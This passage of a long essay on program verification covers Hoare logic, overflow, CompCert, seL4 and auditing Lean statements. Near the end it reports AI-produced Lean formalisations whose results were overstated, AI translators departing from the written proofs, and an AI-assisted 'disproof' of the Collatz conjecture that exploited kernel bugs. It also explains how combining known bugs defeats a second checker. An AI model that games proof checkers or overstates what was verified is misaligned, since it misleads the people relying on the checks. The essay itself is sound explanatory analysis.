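It doesn't show that the program ever finishes, though. Without the instruction i := i+1, the program would run forever for any n above 0, yet it would still meet the specification, because there would be no final state in which the sum could be wrong. To prove termination, one finds a quantity that gets smaller on each round and can't fall below zero, here n−i. Turing had already suggested this method.

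Rules for termination are easy to get wrong. Apt and Olderog describe a calculus for recursive procedures that Apt had stated in 1981, without proof, was sound for termination. In 1990 other researchers found that it could "prove" that a procedure that does nothing but call itself terminates. One rule required a proof to assume the result for a counter value n and derive it for n+1. But other rules allowed the proof to substitute for n or quantify over it, and so to use the assumption for values it didn't cover. The fix was to require that n be treated as a constant, much like the condition on generalisation in first-order logic.

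### What happens on an 8-bit machine

The semantics above uses mathematical integers, which have no largest member. A machine that stores signed numbers in 8 bits can represent only −128 to 127. Our program works on it up to n=15, where the sum is 120. For n=16 the sum is 136, which doesn't fit. Hoare described three ways for a machine to handle overflow, and they give different results here:

| Treatment of overflow | What happens for n=16 |
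|---|---|
| Strict: the result doesn't exist | the program never completes |
| Firm boundary: use the largest number | s=127 |
| Modulo: wrap around | s=136−256=−120 |

The specification still holds under strict overflow because the program has no final state, but the answer is wrong under a firm boundary or wrap-around.

Even if we reinterpret + and × throughout the calculus as the machine's wrap-around operations, proving 2s=n(n+1) doesn't prove that s is the sum. The derivation is still valid, because it uses only laws that wrap-around arithmetic obeys, so the equation is true at the end. But when n is 16, s ends up as −120, which is not the sum, and the equation still holds because the machine computes both 2×(−120) and 16×17 as 16. Concluding that s is the sum requires dividing both sides by 2, which wrap-around arithmetic doesn't allow.

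The remedy is to add n≤15 to the precondition and prove that no value exceeds 127. Hoare recommended stating any machine-dependent assumption as a precondition, so that whoever moves the program to another machine knows what to check. Signed overflow in C follows none of Hoare's three treatments, because the language standard gives a program no meaning once overflow happens. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) noted that several compilers treated x+1>x as always true, yet computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer.

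### How complete such a calculus can be

Hoare's calculus can't derive every true triple {P} C {Q} about arithmetic. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (2025) gives a short argument based on the command skip, which does nothing. The triple {true} skip {A} is true exactly when the formula A is true, so a complete calculus would derive every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel showed is impossible.

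This failure has nothing to do with programs, so in 1978 Stephen Cook separated it out. A calculus is relatively complete in Cook's sense if it derives every true {P} S {Q} when the consequence rule may use any true assertion without proof. The assertion language also has to be expressive, which means that for every P and S, some formula is true in exactly the states that S can reach from a state where P is true. Otherwise a proof might need an intermediate assertion that the language can't express. The language of arithmetic is expressive for the natural numbers because a single number can encode a whole run of a program.

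Under these conditions Hoare's calculus is complete for programs with loops. The hard part of the proof is finding an invariant for any true triple {P} while B do S {Q}. Apt and Olderog describe Edmund Clarke's choice, an assertion R that is true in exactly those states from which the loop, if it finishes, ends with Q true.

- P implies R, because {P} while B do S {Q} is true.
- If B is false, the loop stops at once, so R implies Q.
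- If R and B are true and the body runs once, whatever the loop does next is the rest of a run that started with R true. So R is still true.

For the summing program, this recipe gives nearly the invariant we guessed. If the loop starts with i≤n, it ends with 2s=n(n+1) exactly when 2s=i(i+1) at the start.

Clarke also proved in 1979 that no sound and relatively complete calculus of this kind exists for languages that combine five features:

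- procedures that take other procedures as parameters
- recursion
- static scope, where the place of a name in the program text settles what it refers to
- global variables
- procedures declared inside other procedures

No such calculus can exist for a language with all five features. Suppose one did, and let the variables take only the values 0 and 1. The formula {true} S {false} is true exactly when S runs forever on every input. We could then decide whether S does this by searching all derivations for {true} S {false} while running S on each of its finitely many inputs, since either we would find a derivation or S would halt on some input. But Clarke showed that a program with all five features can simulate a machine with an unlimited queue by storing the queue in its nested procedure calls, and no mechanical method can decide whether such machines halt.

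Clarke claimed that dropping any one of the features would remove the obstacle. His argument for the case without global variables turned out to be wrong, although the claim was right. A calculus for that case did not appear until 1989, in a paper of over 90 pages.

### Computing invariants automatically

Relative completeness guarantees that an invariant exists, but someone still has to find it. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a theory of how one program can compute invariants for another. The analysing program gives up precision to do this. It computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the analysed program can produce and possibly others. A common choice is an interval [a, b], which contains all numbers from a to b.

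Let f be an operation on numbers and F the analyser's version of it on intervals. F is sound if f(x, y) is in F(A, B) whenever x is in the interval A and y is in the interval B. F(A, B) may also contain numbers that are not possible results.

For addition, the analyser uses the rule [a, b]+[c, d]=[a+c, b+d]. If a≤x≤b and c≤y≤d, adding the inequalities gives a+c≤x+y≤b+d, so the rule is sound. Sound operations can be chained because each one's output interval contains the true value, as the next one requires of its input. Neural network verifiers rely on the same argument when they pass intervals from layer to layer.

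Intervals are subtracted by the rule [a, b]−[c, d]=[a−d, b−c]. If x is in [1, 3], the analyser computes x−x as [1−3, 3−1]=[−2, 2]. This interval is correct because it contains the real answer, which is always 0, but it is wide because the rule uses only the endpoints and ignores that both numbers are the same x. The analyser can therefore prove that x−x is at most 2 but not that it is at most 1.

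For a loop, the analyser looks for intervals that contain the variables' starting values. If the variables are within these intervals before the loop body runs, they must also be within them afterwards. Such intervals form an invariant, and the proof of the loop rule shows that they still hold when the loop ends. In the summing program with n between 0 and 15, the interval for i grows to [0, 15] and stays there. The upper bound for s rises through 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on to 120, but then continues to 135 and 150, because separate intervals for s and i can't express that a large s occurs only with a large i. Analysers usually stop such a sequence by replacing the growing bound with infinity. The analyser then warns that s may overflow 8 bits, although it never does for these n. A method that needs no human help and misses no errors will produce some false alarms like this one.

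A sound rule is guaranteed to cover every result only under the semantics used in its proof. Our rule gives the interval [200, 200] for 100+100, but on an 8-bit machine with wrap-around the result is −56. Rounding causes a similar mismatch for neural networks on real hardware.

### What happened to software with proofs

Hoare pointed out that a proof about program text applies to the running program only if the hardware and the compiler, which translates the text into machine instructions, conform to the axioms. Hoare suggested that these could be proved correct too. Two well-known projects have since done much of this for software that people use.

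CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C. Leroy reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that he wrote it and proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The main theorem in the CompCert manual is semantic preservation: if the compiler turns a source program into machine-level code without reporting an error, the code behaves in a way that the semantics of the source program allows. A property proved of the source therefore holds for the compiled code. The theorem establishes only soundness, since a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. Version 3.16 of CompCert (2025) produces assembly code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors.

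Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard. If the same program prints different numbers when compiled by different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and produced wrong code for another without warning.

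Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, but in different places from those in the other compilers. Six wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. One made the expression −1 <= (1 && x) evaluate to false. Two more bugs came from the formal semantics of PowerPC assembly, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler could emit an instruction with −44432 in that field. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected it. Csmith found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster, although all the other compilers had bugs there. After the developers extended the proof to more of the front end, about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the development version.

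This is strong evidence that the proof worked, though not for floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, which Csmith did not generate. Engineers have since used CompCert in dangerous equipment. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear control system that uses CompCert and strictly avoids the extensions that CompCert's proof does not cover.

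The other project is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers have proved functional correctness (the kernel behaves exactly as its specification describes), integrity and confidentiality. Functional correctness rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows. The proofs extend to the binary code, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors an automatic tool checks the compiler's output, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. The proofs still assume that the hardware, the boot code, some assembly code and devices that write directly to memory work correctly. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, so it doesn't rule out a program obtaining a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems'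 *The seL4 verification project* lists timing channels and a version for several processor cores as work in progress.

Proofs for less mature software leave more room for trouble. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when machines crash. The team found 16 bugs:

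| Where | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (code connecting the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 |

In Verdi's shim layer, for instance, the server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Another Verdi bug was in code generated from a verified function. The function was mathematically correct, but it called itself once for each missing log entry, and with more than 500,000 entries it ran out of memory for nested calls. Like our 8-bit sum, it ran into a limit that the semantics left out.

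IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to include it. The worst bug was in a tool that ran IronFleet's verifier. When the underlying prover crashed, the tool failed to detect the error message and reported success, so any program would pass, including one that asserted "false".

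Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, and that absence is as informative as the bugs they found. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers spent more than eight months on the study, looking specifically for protocol bugs. A year's bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are much larger and have many more users than the verified ones, so the counts aren't comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

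One response is to extend the proofs to cover more of the system, which used to take too much work for most projects. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel on RISC-V with AI agents* (2026) does this for xv6, a small teaching kernel that was not designed for verification. Separation logic extends Hoare's calculus to handle pointers. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The proof covers the actual bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. It still relies on the Rocq proof checker and a formal model of the RISC-V processor and its devices. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in an existing part of the processor model.

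## How to check that the formal meanings are the intended ones

A soundness theorem takes its formal definitions as given, even if one contains a mistake, as the processor model used for the xv6 kernel did. The logician J. Barkley Rosser asked anyone who offered a precise definition in place of a vague idea, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), an attack on program verification, opens with his question.

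### The squeezing argument

For first-order logic, there is an answer to Rosser that comes close to a proof. A sentence is formally valid if it is true in all interpretations, and the domain of an interpretation is a set. Mathematicians had an informal notion of logical truth long before anyone defined interpretations, and it isn't obvious that the two notions agree. Set theorists, for instance, reason about all sets, but by the standard axioms no set contains all sets, so no interpretation has all of them as its domain. The definition alone therefore doesn't rule out a sentence that is true in every interpretation but false of the universe of sets.

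In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel argued that this can't happen. Call a sentence informally valid if it is true in every structure whatsoever, whether or not its domain is a set. Then for every first-order sentence A:

1. If A is derivable, A is informally valid. To see this, go through the axioms and rules as in the soundness proof. The checks never use the assumption that the domain is a set.
2. If A is informally valid, A is formally valid, because structures whose domain is a set are among the structures.
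3. If A is formally valid, A is derivable. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

The three steps form a circle of implications, so the same sentences are derivable, informally valid and formally valid. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) describes the general pattern of such a "squeezing argument". One shows that an informal concept lies between a narrow precise concept and a wide one, then proves that the two precise concepts coincide.

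Only step 3 is a theorem. Steps 1 and 2 connect an informal concept to formal ones, and Chow (2016), in the mailing-list post *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, insists that this part of the argument is not mathematical. That seems right, but the argument still makes Rosser's question much easier. We only have to accept that the rules are safe and that set-sized structures are structures, instead of judging whether the formal definition fits the informal notion for infinitely many sentences.

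People disagree about which informal notion Kreisel captured. Dean and Kurokawa say that most commentators take the extra structures to be those whose domains are too large to be sets. They object that this distinction arose from the paradoxes of set theory around 1900, whereas Kreisel was interested in a notion mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century. They add that Kreisel's remarks also fit the familiar idea that a valid sentence is one that can't possibly be false.

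The choice matters, because step 2 fails if we take the familiar idea literally. "All bachelors are unmarried" can't be false, but it isn't formally valid, because an interpretation may assign any sets to the two predicates. The step works if we count only sentences whose logical words alone guarantee their truth, but that notion is already close to truth in all structures. Some logicians also dispute step 1. Intuitionists reject "A or not A", and others doubt that "something exists", which classical logic derives, is a truth of logic. So the argument works for people whose informal notion of validity already includes the classical rules, as Kreisel thought the notion in mathematical practice does.

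Designers of other calculi usually lack step 3. Second-order logic, for example, has no complete calculus for its standard semantics, so some formally valid sentences can't be derived, and the informal notion of validity could lie anywhere between derivability and formal validity.

### Unintended models of arithmetic

A similar gap opens in arithmetic, where Gödel's sentence G is true but not derivable in PA. Since we can't derive all the truths, we might at least hope to write axioms that are true of the natural numbers and of nothing else. Here is a first attempt, with x+1 for the number after x:

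- x+1≠0
- if x+1=y+1, then x=y
- x+0=x
- x+(y+1)=(x+y)+1

These axioms are also true if we add an object, ∞, to the natural numbers and let any sum involving ∞ be ∞. Then ∞+1=∞, so we can't derive from the axioms the obvious fact that no number is its own successor. Anyone who tried would fail and might notice that something was missing. The missing principle is induction, which makes the derivation short. We know that 0+1≠0, and if x+1≠x then (x+1)+1≠x+1 by the second axiom, so the fact holds for every x.

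Induction rules out ∞, but not every unintended interpretation. As we saw, even the set of all true sentences of arithmetic has an interpretation containing an object c that can't be reached by counting up from 0. Below c are c−1, c−2 and so on, never reaching 0. Every sentence of arithmetic has the same truth value in this interpretation as in the natural numbers, so we can't distinguish the two by any test written in the language of arithmetic.

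In 1888, Richard Dedekind found a way to exclude c. If induction holds for every set of objects in the domain, not only for the sets that a formula defines, we can apply it to the set of objects reachable from 0. That set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so it contains everything in the domain, and c can't exist. But we then have to fix the meaning of "every set", and if we do that with first-order axioms for sets, those axioms also have unintended models.

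Most people still feel sure which numbers they mean. Wright (1994) describes this as the intuition that formal number theory must fit a "very definite pre-formal conception" of the natural numbers. He contrasts it with Wittgenstein's view that no notion of arithmetical truth that goes beyond what can be derived is defensible.

Unintended models do little harm to someone who only wants to rely on derived theorems. If the axioms are true of the natural numbers, so is everything we derive from them, even when the theorems are also true of other structures.

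### Three attacks on program verification

The intended meaning of software is usually whatever its users need, and few users understand what they need as clearly as they understand the natural numbers. De Millo and colleagues thought this was one of several reasons program verification was bound to fail.

De Millo and colleagues' main argument was that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used the result. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Nobody, they argued, reads a program verification in this way. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line package to a verifier, returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and can believe it only as an act of faith.

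They also objected that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other informally. A proof that the program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, but in real projects developers keep changing each in light of the other. Real specifications can also be enormous. For example, the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

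The journal published readers' letters in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, accepted the informal step and included it in his definition of correctness. He called a program correct if it satisfies its specification, and a specification correct if it is what the users wanted, and held that only the first can be proved. He expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to be like the behaviour of workers who obey every rule to the letter. For example, a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it.

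Joshua Turner was less hopeful, arguing that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the one it specifies and just as likely to contain mistakes, so a verifier can only show that two encodings agree. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, couldn't recall a single time when a correctness proof would have been useful. The expensive mistakes had been in the specifications, and fixing them often meant rewriting much of the system.

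The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared an unverified program to a conjecture, and wanted the journal to require a demonstration of correctness for each program it published. De Millo and colleagues replied that no objective evidence showed that verification worked as well as ordinary testing.

That was a fair challenge in 1979, but the tests of CompCert have since provided that evidence. A small program can now check the 20,000 lines, so nobody has to read them. The point about the informal step has held up much better, as IronFleet's incomplete specification showed. Turner was right about cases where the specification is as long as the program. But it is often far shorter, and even agreement between two long encodings is useful evidence if their writers were unlikely to make the same mistake. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport wrote that the 1979 paper made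 excellent observations. He thought it had contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

"The Limits of Correctness", a 1985 essay by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, centres on the informal step. It discusses a false alarm from 5 October 1960, when the missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet attack on the United States. The officers in charge doubted the report, and the radar had in fact detected the rising moon. Smith argued that such a system could meet its specification and still raise the alarm, because the designers' model of the world had left out the moon. A proof can relate a program to a model, but not the model to the world. Every model leaves something out, yet the computer's actions have effects in the real world.

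Smith was right that no proof would have put the moon into the model. Testing the program in a simulator wouldn't have helped either, since the simulator's designers would probably have forgotten the moon too. The example supports trying the system in the real world, with people who can overrule it, before anybody depends on it. Proving the software correct as well would still have removed other causes of false alarms. A proof can also help people look for omissions, because its assumptions are written down for them to question, as in the list that seL4's developers publish.

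The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988), arguing that the term "program verification" is ambiguous. We can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. A program is a "causal model" of that structure that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. He concluded that completely reliable verification of program performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

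The joint letter *Editorial Process Verification* accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, which had never aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later maintained that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If both sides meant what they wrote, they had little left to argue about. A proof about a program, together with a model of the machine, lets us predict what the machine will do, but the prediction is only as accurate as the model. Engineers rely on calculations about bridges under the same condition. Fetzer's argument holds against anyone who omits that condition and claims that the machine itself has been proved correct.

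### How to audit a formal statement

None of these arguments shows that the informal step has to be done badly. In a proof assistant the formal statement is a definite piece of text, and people have worked out ways to check it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, begins with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers:

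`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. In Lean the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³+0³=0³.

**Small cases.** A reader might miss the zero, but a short program that tries small values would not. With n=3 and each of a, b and c either 0 or 1, there are eight cases, and three of them are counterexamples:

| a | b | c | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
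| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0+0=0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0+1=1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1+0=1 |

The list also helps check the repair. Someone who noticed only the first counterexample might forbid a, b and c from all being 0, which would leave the other two counterexamples. Requiring a and b to be positive removes all three.

A false statement is a fairly harmless mistake, because nobody can prove it unless the checker has a bug. A statement that is true for the wrong reason is worse. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. Testing small cases would find no counterexample, so an auditor should also look for at least one object that satisfies the conditions.

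Default values can hide the same problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example: let m be the least natural number n for which x+y=n has no solution in natural numbers, let r=1/(m+1), and show that (r+1)²=r²+2r+1. There is no such m, because x=n and y=0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean sets m to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the proof. The theorem about r is true, but the number described in the text doesn't exist. To catch this, the auditor has to know about the default or ask for a proof that the set isn't empty.

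The auditor has to read every definition that the statement depends on, but can ignore the proof, however long it is. For the Riemann hypothesis, these definitions were already in Mathlib, where experts had checked them. But Buzzard reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Mathlib doesn't define most of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups on the list that belong to no infinite family, so this code defines them. Buzzard hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he considered the proof by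 far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

Here, a proof can be evidence that its own statement is correct, though this may seem circular. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a mistake had put some other group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing, so the statement would be false and could have no proof. The proof is therefore good evidence that nothing is missing from the list, but it doesn't protect against a list that is too long. One entry broad enough to include every finite group would make the theorem trivial. The proof also doesn't protect against a definition of "simple" that is too narrow, since the theorem would then be about fewer groups. Proving that every group on the list is simple, and that some well-known simple groups meet the definition, would deal with much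 of both problems.

Sometimes the auditor only has to compare the paper's main theorem with the main theorem in its code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 results, out of the 290 that had code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had described the files only as code that goes with the papers, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

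**Test lemmas.** Another way to check a definition is to prove that it has the properties it ought to have. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, point out that a proof of mul x y = mul y x doesn't establish that multiplication is commutative unless "mul" really is multiplication. The choice of lemma matters. Commutativity is a weak test, because addition passes it, and so does a function that always returns 0. For natural numbers these two lemmas are much better:

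- mul x 0 = 0
- mul x (y+1) = mul x y + x

Induction on y shows that multiplication is the only function that satisfies both. Few definitions have such a short and complete set of tests, but it is worth looking for lemmas that a plausible wrong definition would fail.

Two people can also formalise the same idea separately and then prove their versions equivalent. Suppose that one states Fermat's Last Theorem for positive natural numbers and the other for nonzero integers. The integer version implies the natural-number version because positive numbers are nonzero integers. Conversely, any integer counterexample gives a positive one. If the exponent n is even, we can drop the minus signs, and if n is odd, we can move negative terms to the other side of the equation. If the first person had forgotten to exclude 0, the proof that the integer version implies the natural-number version would have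 failed, because the integer version doesn't cover 0. This method can find a mistake that only one person made, but not a misunderstanding that both share. De Millo and colleagues' demand for independence therefore applies here, and two versions from the same AI model may not meet it.

Having fewer definitions to audit also helps. Avigad and colleagues used Lean to check part of a system that certifies, for a blockchain, that a program has run to completion. The system expresses this claim as equations about tables of numbers, and they proved that if the equations have a solution, a run of the program exists. To accept this result, readers have to trust a formal definition of what each machine instruction does. But for some programs, including one that checks digital signatures, they had already proved that a completed run implies the high-level fact the user cares about. For these programs,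 the two proofs together show that a solution to the equations implies that fact. This would hold even if the definition of the machine were wrong, so readers need to check only the formal statements of the equations and of the high-level fact.

### When an AI translates the proof

People who use AI to turn a written proof into Lean often want to know whether the formal statement is the intended one and also whether the written proof is correct. Lean can accept the formal proof even if the written one is wrong, because the AI may have proved the same theorem in another way.

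Bastounis and colleagues started with a faulty written proof that x³−x²−x+1 is never negative when x≥−1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x−1)(x+1)², but at x=0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x+1)(x−1)². Lean rightly accepted that proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

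This is to be expected, because the AI usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing rewards it for staying close to the text. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma concerns a function φ obtained from another function, F, by inverting a differential operator. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m+4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m+5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean code also bound a term involving pressure in different ways and get different bounds.

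The mismatch over derivatives is real, but it isn't a sign of a mistake in the paper. We can check the paper's count by splitting F into waves of frequency k, where k ranges over a two-dimensional grid:

1. Controlling m+4 derivatives of F makes the wave of frequency k at most a constant times (1+|k|)^−(m+4).
2. Inverting the operator multiplies this by at most a constant times (1+|k|).
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|^m.

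The result is at most a constant times (1+|k|)^−3. About r grid points lie at a distance near r from the origin, so the sum over all frequencies behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough. The Lean proof uses a power of −4 instead, which requires one more derivative but does not weaken the final theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But the Lean code does not guarantee the rest of the paper. A reader who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up can rely on the checked theorem, if its statement is the intended one. The paper's lemma is checked in Lean only for the version with m+5 derivatives, so a reader who wants to use the stronger version elsewhere has to check it by other means. A mathematician who wants to learn why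 the theorem is true needs the written argument, which other people still have to referee.

Translation can also go wrong in the statements themselves, which is more serious. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, members of the Lean community soon examined the results. For one book, Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry folder, Brian Nugent found that the project had proved only results that were already in Mathlib. Every declaration had passed Lean, and Meta had mostly used other AIs to check whether its translations were faithful.

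### Does a worst-case theorem make auditing hopeless?

Bastounis and colleagues also generalise the example of the missing least number to a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. Let p₀, p₁, p₂, … be a list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x₉. Suppose a textbook picks one of them, pₑ, and defines m as the least n for which pₑ = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉. A faithful translator has to know whether m exists. They prove that no program can answer this correctly for every e, even with an oracle that can tell whether any given program halts.

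The proof relies on the ability of polynomial equations to imitate computers. For every program, the list contains a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. So m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The oracle can determine whether the program halts on any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs to check. With more complicated definitions of m, the problem can reach every level of a standard hierarchy of undecidable problems. The paper's informal summary is that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem".

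For someone auditing a single statement, the theorem rules out only a translator that handles every case and always gives an answer. In the example above, x+y=n, one line was enough to show that m doesn't exist. Maurer answered the same kind of argument in 1979, when critics cited general limits on deciding formulas. He replied that our inability to verify all correct programs doesn't make it futile to verify one. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", as Bastounis and colleagues recognise.

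A translator can also avoid the question by including the existence of m in the statement as something to be proved. A translation can be faithful without being true. Lean won't accept the result as proved until someone proves that m exists, which the textbook's author should have done anyway.

Every sound calculus leaves the existence of m unsettled for some e. Otherwise a program could search the calculus's derivations for the answer, which would contradict the theorem. But nobody has traced the mistakes in real translations to this difficulty. In Bastounis and colleagues' simplest example, an AI is supposed to state that there are infinitely many odd numbers but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and have proofs in Lean, and anybody who reads them can see the difference. People also found the mismatches in Meta's textbooks and OpenAI's 38 results by looking. An auditor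 is much more likely to fail because there are 5,600 lines of definitions to check than because a polynomial is undecidable.

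## How to prove that the proof checker is correct

An auditor can skip the steps of a long formal proof and read only its statement, because a program has checked every step. If that program has a bug, it may accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture. Less than three months later, Lean included a checker with its own correctness proof.

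### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean's calculus is a type theory. Its basic statements have the form e : t, which means that the expression e has type t. For example, 5 has type ℕ, and the function that doubles a number has type ℕ→ℕ. Propositions are types too, and a proof of a proposition is an expression of that type. A proof of A→B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Four of the rules are, slightly simplified:

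- Application: from f : A→B and a : A, derive f a : B. If A and B are propositions, this is modus ponens.
- Abstraction: if b : B whenever x : A, derive (fun x => b) : A→B.
- Computation: (fun x => b) a equals b with a in place of x.
- Conversion: from e : t, derive e : t′, provided that t and t′ are equal by computation.

By the conversion rule, a proof of 4=4 is also a proof of 2+2=4, because 2+2 computes to 4.

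Types also have types. ℕ belongs to Type, Type belongs to Type 1, and so on, since a type of all types would lead to a contradiction. Users can also declare inductive types by listing the ways to construct their members. The natural numbers, for instance, have the constructors "0" and "the successor of n". The proposition False is an inductive type with no constructors, so it should have no proofs. A proof of False would let users prove every other proposition.

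Instead of writing these expressions out, people and AIs usually write shorter commands, which a much larger program, the elaborator, expands into full proofs. The kernel then works out the type of each proof and compares it with the theorem. Bugs in the elaborator do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proofs that result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Lean can also export its proofs to a file, so other people can check them again with their own kernels. Chris Bailey wrote one such kernel, nanoda, in the programming language Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

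### A bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add 1; then repeat. The Collatz conjecture is that this always leads to 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.)

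The bug concerned nested inductive types, which occur inside another type in their own declaration. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. For such a declaration, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special version of "list" for lists of trees, and checks that type. But some types have a parameter that their constructors never use. Whatever the user supplied for such a parameter was missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. A user could put an expression there that broke the typing rules and use it to prove False.

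Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof contained an expression that the official kernel never checked and that the old version of nanoda checked and accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report.

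An accidental false proof would have to trigger a bug in both checkers, which is very unlikely. But someone deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted needs only one known bug in each checker and a way to combine them. A second checker still makes this harder, but only if it is up to date.

Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the argument that the kernel failed to check. The exploit used a program that sent its declaration straight to the kernel, so some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, and if the kernel's soundness depended on the elaborator, users would have to trust both.

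### The bug hunt in August

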